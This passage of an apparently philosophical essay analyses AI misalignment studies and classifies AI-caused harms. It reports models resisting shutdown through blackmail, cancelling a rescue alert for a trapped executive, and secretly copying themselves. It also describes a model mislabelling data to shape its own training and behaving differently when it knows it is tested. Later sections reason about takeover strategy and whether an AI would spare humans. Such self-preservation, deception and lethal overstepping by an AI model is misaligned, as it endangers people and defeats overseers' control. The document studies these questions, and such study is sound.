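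The models also stopped help from reaching a man who was already in danger, rather than attacking anyone. Cancelling a call that has gone out is worse than failing to make one, and resembles turning back an ambulance. An agent can intend a death it brings about this way, as McMahan's passer-by does in leaving an accident victim to die for his organs. But an AI willing to block a rescue might not be willing to release a poison.

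Some models may have suspected a test, and a model that believes nobody is really in the server room can hardly intend a real death. VentureBeat reports that Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it thought it was being tested. This difference gives some reason to doubt that suspicion of a test explains most of the bad behaviour.

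A model's written reasoning may also not be what causes its decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Thought Branches*, using the blackmail scenario and four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model rewrite everything from that point on 100 times, so that they could compare what it did with and without a given thought.

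Removing statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. These were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like after-the-fact rationalisations than causes.

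That is a good reason not to rely much on DeepSeek-R1's remark about the wipe, but it doesn't show that the threat of replacement had no effect, because the emails still contained the threat after the sentence about survival was removed. Salib reports that when there was no threat, the models did not blackmail anyone or leak secrets, apart from a single leak by one model. This comparison is better evidence about the models' aims than anything they wrote, although it doesn't cover the rescue alert.

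Studies that classify a model's motives from text can mistake a side effect for a purpose. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asked models to write a "superficial thought" and an "inner thought", and had another model judge whether self-preservation drove the decision. The judge had to answer yes if the decision contained an action that "serves to preserve" the model. But an action can serve to preserve a model without that being its purpose, so this scoring would count a survival benefit as a motive even when it was only a side effect.

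### Later models and later training

Models have changed a lot since the experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the bad behaviour and for training that would remove it. They think Claude tended to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AIs do in such stories. In one of their tests on sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

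Training Claude on examples of AIs that resisted similar temptations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. Claude's written reasoning also changed after this training. In one example, it listed five options, including blackmail and honest persuasion, and decided to accept the shutdown.

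Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test, while Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. But the three tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. None included the rescue alert, so they don't show how often newer models would cancel it.

Part of the improvement may also come from models recognising the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of knowing it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 2025 rates.

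Lynch and colleagues tested 2026 models from six developers in new simulations, none of which repeated the rescue alert. One simulation came close to version C. They told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to accept a shutdown gracefully, and its operator then asked it to finish its work and close down. Gemini copied its memory files to a public site and, when the operator objected, made a secret copy. It resisted the shutdown without harming anyone, but it had no lethal option, so the run doesn't show that it would have chosen a harmless option over a lethal one.

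### Experiments that would separate the possibilities

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how to test for an aim. They asked models to label whether a second AI had obeyed its operator. The second AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the instructions said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, but only 3.3% of the time when they said that the *opposite* label would have that effect. The conversation was identical in both cases, so the expected effect on training must have influenced the label.

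The models were also given a harmless alternative, a third label for declining to answer. Most of the Claude models' answers then used that label, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Those cases are informative because the model could have avoided taking part but chose to influence the outcome.

Researchers could change the trapped-executive scenario in similar ways:

- **A harmless alternative.** The model can revoke Kyle's access to the system, which would reliably prevent the replacement. A model that wants only to stay in operation should do this and let the alert through.
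- **Temporary incapacity.** Rescuers will save Kyle, but he will be unconscious until it is too late to replace the model. Only a model with some further reason for wanting him dead should cancel the alert.
- **A deputy.** Someone else will carry out the replacement whatever happens to Kyle. Cancelling the alert would then do nothing for the model's survival.
- **The reverse consequence.** Kyle is the only executive who wants to *keep* the model. If it lets him die anyway, it isn't protecting itself.

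A model that cancels the alert in all four variations might intend Kyle's death, but it might also be acting out the story that Kutasov and colleagues describe, or have misunderstood what the alert was for. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could rewrite the scenario as a dull office routine, give the AI a different name, or state that the alert isn't a drill. They would also need several wordings of each variation because of the problem in the C-4 example.

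These experiments could show whether a model wants someone dead or merely out of the way, but they couldn't settle the dispute between the strict view and its critics over version A. Both sides accept that a coma would have been enough for the AI, so both expect it to take a harmless alternative when it has one. They disagree about what it intended when it killed, whether or not it had such an alternative.

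Evidence about how the model carried out its plan would be more useful. Suppose that after cancelling the alert it could check either Kyle's pulse or whether he was still logged in. The treacherous spy in Finnis and colleagues' example made sure his guest was dead. If the model likewise kept checking Kyle's pulse, it would seem to have adopted his death as a step in its plan, whereas checking only the login would suggest that it hadn't. Neither would be proof, since checking a pulse is also a sensible way to find out whether someone can still act.

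Researchers might also look inside the model. If they can suppress its internal signs of recognising a test, they might also be able to suppress whatever represents Kyle's death while leaving intact whatever represents his being unable to act. If the model then stopped cancelling the alert, his death would have played some part in its decision. But this wouldn't establish that the model intended his death, because it could have stopped after losing track of what cancelling would achieve or what was happening in the server room. If researchers found only one representation, of Kyle being out of the way, that would be good evidence for the single-variable diagram, in which the question of whether the model intended his death has no separate answer.

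## Where obstacle removal belongs among kinds of AI harm

People who record AI incidents or list AI risks have to classify a death even when nobody can establish whether the AI intended it. One natural scheme has three labels. A harm is terminal if the AI seeks it for its own sake, instrumental if the AI seeks it as a means, and incidental if it is a by-product. An AI that kills people simply because it wants them dead does terminal harm. Most people would say that an AI that kills an engineer to frighten his colleagues does instrumental harm. An AI whose factories overheat the planet does incidental harm.

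Obstacle removal looks instrumental, since the AI acts against people because doing so helps it. But a single act can do several kinds of harm, which need not all have the same label. In the shutdown case, the operators become unable to interfere, lose power over their own lives, and die.

### How the four views label the shutdown case

| View | Incapacity (A and B) | Disempowerment (A and B) | Death in A | Death in B |
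|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only incapacity is intended | Instrumental | Incidental, unless the AI's goal requires it | Incidental | Incidental |
| The deaths are intended too | Instrumental | Instrumental | Instrumental | Incidental |
| Targeting is what matters | Direct, eliminative | Direct, eliminative | Direct, eliminative | Direct, eliminative |
| No sharp line exists | Instrumental | No settled label | No settled label | No settled label |

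The first row follows the narrow conception of an intended means that McMahan describes. Finnis and colleagues, who otherwise take a strict view, would probably call the deaths in version A instrumental.

Disempowerment here means the operators' loss of power over their own lives, a much greater loss than being unable to reach a switch. On the strict view, the AI needs the operators only to be unable to reach the switch, so their disempowerment is a side effect. Someone who accepts FitzPatrick's account can reply that having no power over one's life is part of being paralysed or dead, so an AI that intends the paralysis or death also intends the disempowerment.

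Quinn's categories don't fit the three-label scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that some of the harming his doctrine should count against is "arguably not" intentional harming. His test is whether the AI deliberately did something to the operators that harmed them, so every resulting harm falls under the same heading. Sceptics such as Di Nucci could decline to label the deaths in either version.

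Everyone can agree that the AI was trying to stop the operators from interfering. If the AI needs permanent control over humanity, they could also agree that it was trying to disempower people, and they would disagree only about whether it intended the deaths.

### Poison and waste heat

The strict view oddly classes the deaths of operators whom an AI poisons to avoid being shut down as incidental, just like the deaths of villagers from heat when an AI's factories overheat the planet. A register of incidents that followed this view would list only the operators' incapacity as an instrumental harm. It would list the same harm for version C, where the AI locks the operators out and nobody gets hurt.

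A defender of the strict view can reply that the labels are not meant to measure how bad a harm is, and that the register would also record that the AI intended to incapacitate the operators but not the villagers. That is true, but a reader would have to put the two entries together to see the difference. Someone who only counted deaths by label would conclude that the AI intended no harm to any of these people.

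On the view that the deaths are also intended, they fall in a different column from deaths caused by waste heat in version A, but still in the same column in version B.

### Labelling each harm separately

One remedy is to record every label that applies to an act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats outcomes this way, separating human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, which could happen while people remained alive and prosperous. These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Arguing that AI would cause extinction, for example, requires explaining why scattered populations would fail to survive or adapt, while arguing that it would cause disempowerment does not.

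Sienicki and Sienicki classify outcomes rather than intentions, but the same care helps with intentions. It lets someone record that an AI set out to disempower humanity and caused extinction in the process, without choosing one label for the whole catastrophe.

This remedy does not solve the original problem. The person filling in the entry for the deaths in version A still has to choose "instrumental", "incidental" or "disputed". If she holds the strict view, she will write "incidental", just as she would for the waste heat. She also has to decide how many harms to list, which raises the same difficulty as choosing the variables in a causal diagram.

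### Labelling the episode by why the AI targeted people

Another remedy is to give the whole episode one label, based on the AI's reason for acting against people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants the development of superintelligence halted, uses a scheme close to this. MIRI's *The Problem* lists three kinds of behaviour that could lead to extinction:

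- **Resource extraction.** People depend on air, sunlight, water and food, and they are themselves made of material that an AI could use for something else.
- **Competition for control.** People could threaten an AI, if only by building another one with different goals, so it might eliminate them as rivals.
- **Infrastructure proliferation.** An AI too powerful to regard people as a threat might still kill them with the heat and waste from its engineering projects.

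Versions A and B both belong under competition for control, regardless of what the AI strictly intended or how quickly its poison worked. The case of the overheated planet belongs under infrastructure proliferation. Most people would want a classification to sort the cases this way, and doing so doesn't require solving the problem of closeness.

MIRI also compares people who get in an AI's way to a wall. The comparison explains why the AI needs no malice to remove them, but it could support either side of the dispute about intention. Someone who knocks down a wall to get past it may care only about getting past, but it would be strange to deny that he meant to knock it down.

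The main drawback is that a label of this kind is based on the reason for an act, not on how much harm it did. Version C also belongs under competition for control, so a lockout and a massacre would get the same label. "Eliminating" a rival could mean killing people, imprisoning them or taking away their computers.

An AI can also have more than one reason to kill people. If it took them apart for materials before they could build a rival, as Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?*, it would be both removing a threat and collecting raw material. Some victims may not be targets. If the AI in the shutdown case blew up the control room and killed a visitor, the episode would be labelled "competition for control" even though the AI had no reason to act against the visitor.

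MIRI's resource extraction category has a related problem, since it covers both people whose bodies the AI uses and people who suffocate when the AI takes the air. Quinn would call the first group's deaths direct and the second group's indirect, so a scheme based strictly on targeting would need to separate them.

### Adding a class between means and by-products

A third possibility is to create a new class for harms that carry out the AI's means but are not themselves needed. On the strict view, the operators' deaths in version A would belong to it. Unlike the villagers' deaths from heat, these deaths do not result merely from where the victims happened to be. The new class would let a strict theorist distinguish the operators' deaths from the villagers' without conceding that the AI intended to kill.

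*Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* offers a precedent by distinguishing byproducts from side effects. A byproduct comes directly from the causal process the agent intends, while a side effect occurs because that process takes place where people happen to be.

By this test the villagers' deaths are side effects, because the factories would run the same way if nobody lived nearby. The deaths in version A are byproducts, and those in version B probably are too. But if the new class contains only harms that *carry out* the means, the deaths in B fall outside it, because the paralysis had already removed the people as obstacles.

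A class in between would therefore add a new boundary to argue about. That may be worth accepting, because a mistake about closeness would move a death only one step, rather than all the way from "instrumental" to "incidental" as it does with two labels. A more practical drawback is that few people would know what the new label meant, and anyone comparing two registers would have to check that both used it the same way.

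### Testing the remedies on a published scheme

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a decision tree to classify events that kill all or almost all humans. The tree first separates events with an "intent to kill" behind them from unintentional ones. It then divides the intentional events by who had the intent: states, other institutions, individuals or AI. The five resulting categories cover every possible case, and they don't overlap because each scenario goes in the first category that fits.

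The shutdown case has too few victims for this tree, but it is easy to enlarge. Suppose an AI expects humanity to stop its project and either kills everyone (version A) or paralyses everyone with a poison that kills them later (version B). On the strict view, the AI doesn't intend to kill in either version, so both are unintentional. On the view that an AI that kills people to remove them also intends their deaths, version A is intentional killing and version B is unintentional. Someone who follows Quinn can't get an answer from the first question, because it concerns killing and not what the AI set out to do to people.

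The wording of the tree doesn't settle which answer is right, but the examples give some clues. In one scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The company's goal is safety rather than killing, yet Critch and Tsimerman classify the resulting deaths as intentional. They evidently count killing as a means as intentional, so they probably don't hold the strict view. If they don't, version A should go in the category for AI.

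Another of their scenarios makes this less certain. Machines gradually take over the economy and politics, cover farmland with solar panels, and leave people without food. When some people violently try to regain political control, the machines kill them "as pests". This is obstacle removal and sounds deliberate, but it appears in the scenario for *unintentional* extinction, in which nobody is supposed to have the goal of killing humans.

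The best explanation is that the protesters are only a few of the dead, and most of the others starve. However, Critch and Tsimerman also have a rule for cases that begin with an intention to kill only some people, which they compare to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. If almost everyone dies as a result, the whole event counts as intentional. The protesters might have brought back farming if they had won. If so, killing them helped cause the starvation, and the rule seems to make the whole extinction intentional, though that depends on how broadly "as a result" is read.

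The scenario for intentional killing by AI doesn't contain a clear case of obstacle removal either. An AI that runs a social media service realises that people might switch it off, so it acquires new skills and, with another AI, takes over the internet. A war follows between the people who accept the two AIs as their government and those who don't. But once the AIs have an economy that no longer needs people, they harvest the survivors as fuel and building material, so those final deaths are opportunistic in Quinn's terms.

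The rule about overlapping categories could also lead someone to misclassify obstacle removal. Because the unintentional category comes first, someone who thinks both answers about version A are defensible, and applies the rule literally, will classify killing everyone on Earth to prevent interference as unintentional. Critch and Tsimerman probably meant the rule for other cases, such as when a state and an AI both intend to kill. Still, they believe that different categories call for different preventive measures, and measures against a machine economy that neglects farming wouldn't do much about an AI that kills people to protect itself.

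Labelling each harm separately doesn't help, since the tree is only about deaths. A class between means and by-products would help if it became a third possible answer to the tree's first question. But the simplest fix is to change that question to whether anyone deliberately acted against people, expecting the action to kill them. The answer is then yes for versions A and B, for the protesters and for the harvest, and no for the abandoned farms. This question borrows from McMahan's revision of Quinn and, like that revision, depends on what the AI believed.

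One could instead leave the question of intention open. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, such as whether the cause is an AI and whether it acts competently. For a sudden loss of control to a single AI, it lists intent as "Variable", because the AI needs only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, and need not be "intentional in its actions". That avoids a wrong answer, but it also groups an AI that poisons people to stop them with one that overlooks them. It is also hard to see how a system could carry out a plan without intending any of its steps, in the sense of intention used here, so "Variable" makes more sense as a description of the deaths than of the plan.

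### Which line predicts what an AI will do

A classification of AI harms is more useful if harms with the same label behave alike. One test is how much an AI would have to care about people to avoid each harm. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, claims that a tiny concern for people could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but not deaths that help an AI take or keep power. He thinks preventing many of those would take a strong motivation that ranked among the AI's top priorities.

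The reason is the difference in how much the AI would give up. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive as computer simulations of their brains might take closer to a trillionth. An AI that spares people during a takeover, however, risks losing everything.

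An AI's wish to spare people could be strong enough to protect them during its expansion through space but millions of times too weak to protect them during its takeover. Suppose the AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and sparing people during its expansion would mean giving up one of them. It will spare them if it values their lives at more than one galaxy. Now suppose that sparing people during the takeover would lower its chance of winning by one percentage point. That is an average loss of 1% of a billion galaxies, or ten million, so it will spare them only if it values their lives at more than ten million galaxies.

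If this is right, the strict view's labels are poor predictors of whether a slight concern for people would prevent a harm, even if the view is correct about what the AI intends. The labels group the deaths in version A with deaths from waste heat, but a slight concern for people would prevent only the waste heat deaths. The AI's reason for targeting people is a better predictor, because when an AI harms people to stop them from interfering, sparing them tends to put its whole plan at risk.

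Some readers of Greenblatt's notes rejected his premise that an AI's slight concern for humans would save anyone. One pointed out that a galaxy is enormous even if it is only a billionth of the total. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. An AI might likewise slightly prefer that humans survive and still always choose another galaxy over saving them.

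Greenblatt replied that he uses "small motivation" to mean a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. This makes his claim clearer, but it also makes it true by definition, and the reader may well be right that many AIs wouldn't have such a motivation. An AI could also care slightly about the wrong thing. In an example on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI that counts nearly all living things as people builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

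These objections don't eliminate the difference between giving up one galaxy and giving up ten million. But if hardly any AIs have even a slight concern for people, that difference matters little in practice, because people would die in both cases. The distinction helps predict the outcome only for AIs that care enough about people to give up one galaxy for them but not ten million.

How much sparing people would hurt an AI's chances of taking over also varies a good deal. Another reader argued that killing nearly everyone would help almost any misaligned AI that wasn't all-powerful, since people might launch missiles, commit sabotage or build a competitor. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, while an AI that waited could gain power gradually. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing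 30%. He pointed out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Other readers replied that coup leaders usually want people to rule or trade with. If Greenblatt is right about some takeovers, killing people would make the AI less likely to win, so it would spare them even if it didn't care about them.

Version B shows why even the reason for targeting isn't a perfect guide. If the AI had an antidote that stopped the poison from killing without ending the paralysis, and using it took almost no effort, even a slight wish to spare the operators would save them. In version A, the AI would have to find another way of stopping them. So the distinction between A and B, which neither Quinn nor the strict view draws, can affect what happens, but only when an antidote exists. If every poison that reliably paralysed people also killed them, the AI would have to give up a reliable method to save anyone,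 as in A.

By the same reasoning, the general exception for obstacle removal is when harmless restraint takes no more resources than killing and is just as safe for the AI, as permanent confinement was in the numerical example. Deaths from obstacle removal are then as easy to prevent as by-product deaths. By-product deaths can also become harder to prevent. In an industrial race between AIs, a slight concern for humans might no longer prevent deaths from waste heat.

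What an AI would have to give up to spare people is therefore a better predictor than any of the labels, but it is harder to find out because it depends on the AI's options and its opponents' strength. When this is unknown, the AI's reason for targeting people is a reasonable substitute, provided that whoever records the reason also records whether the AI had a harmless way to stop them.
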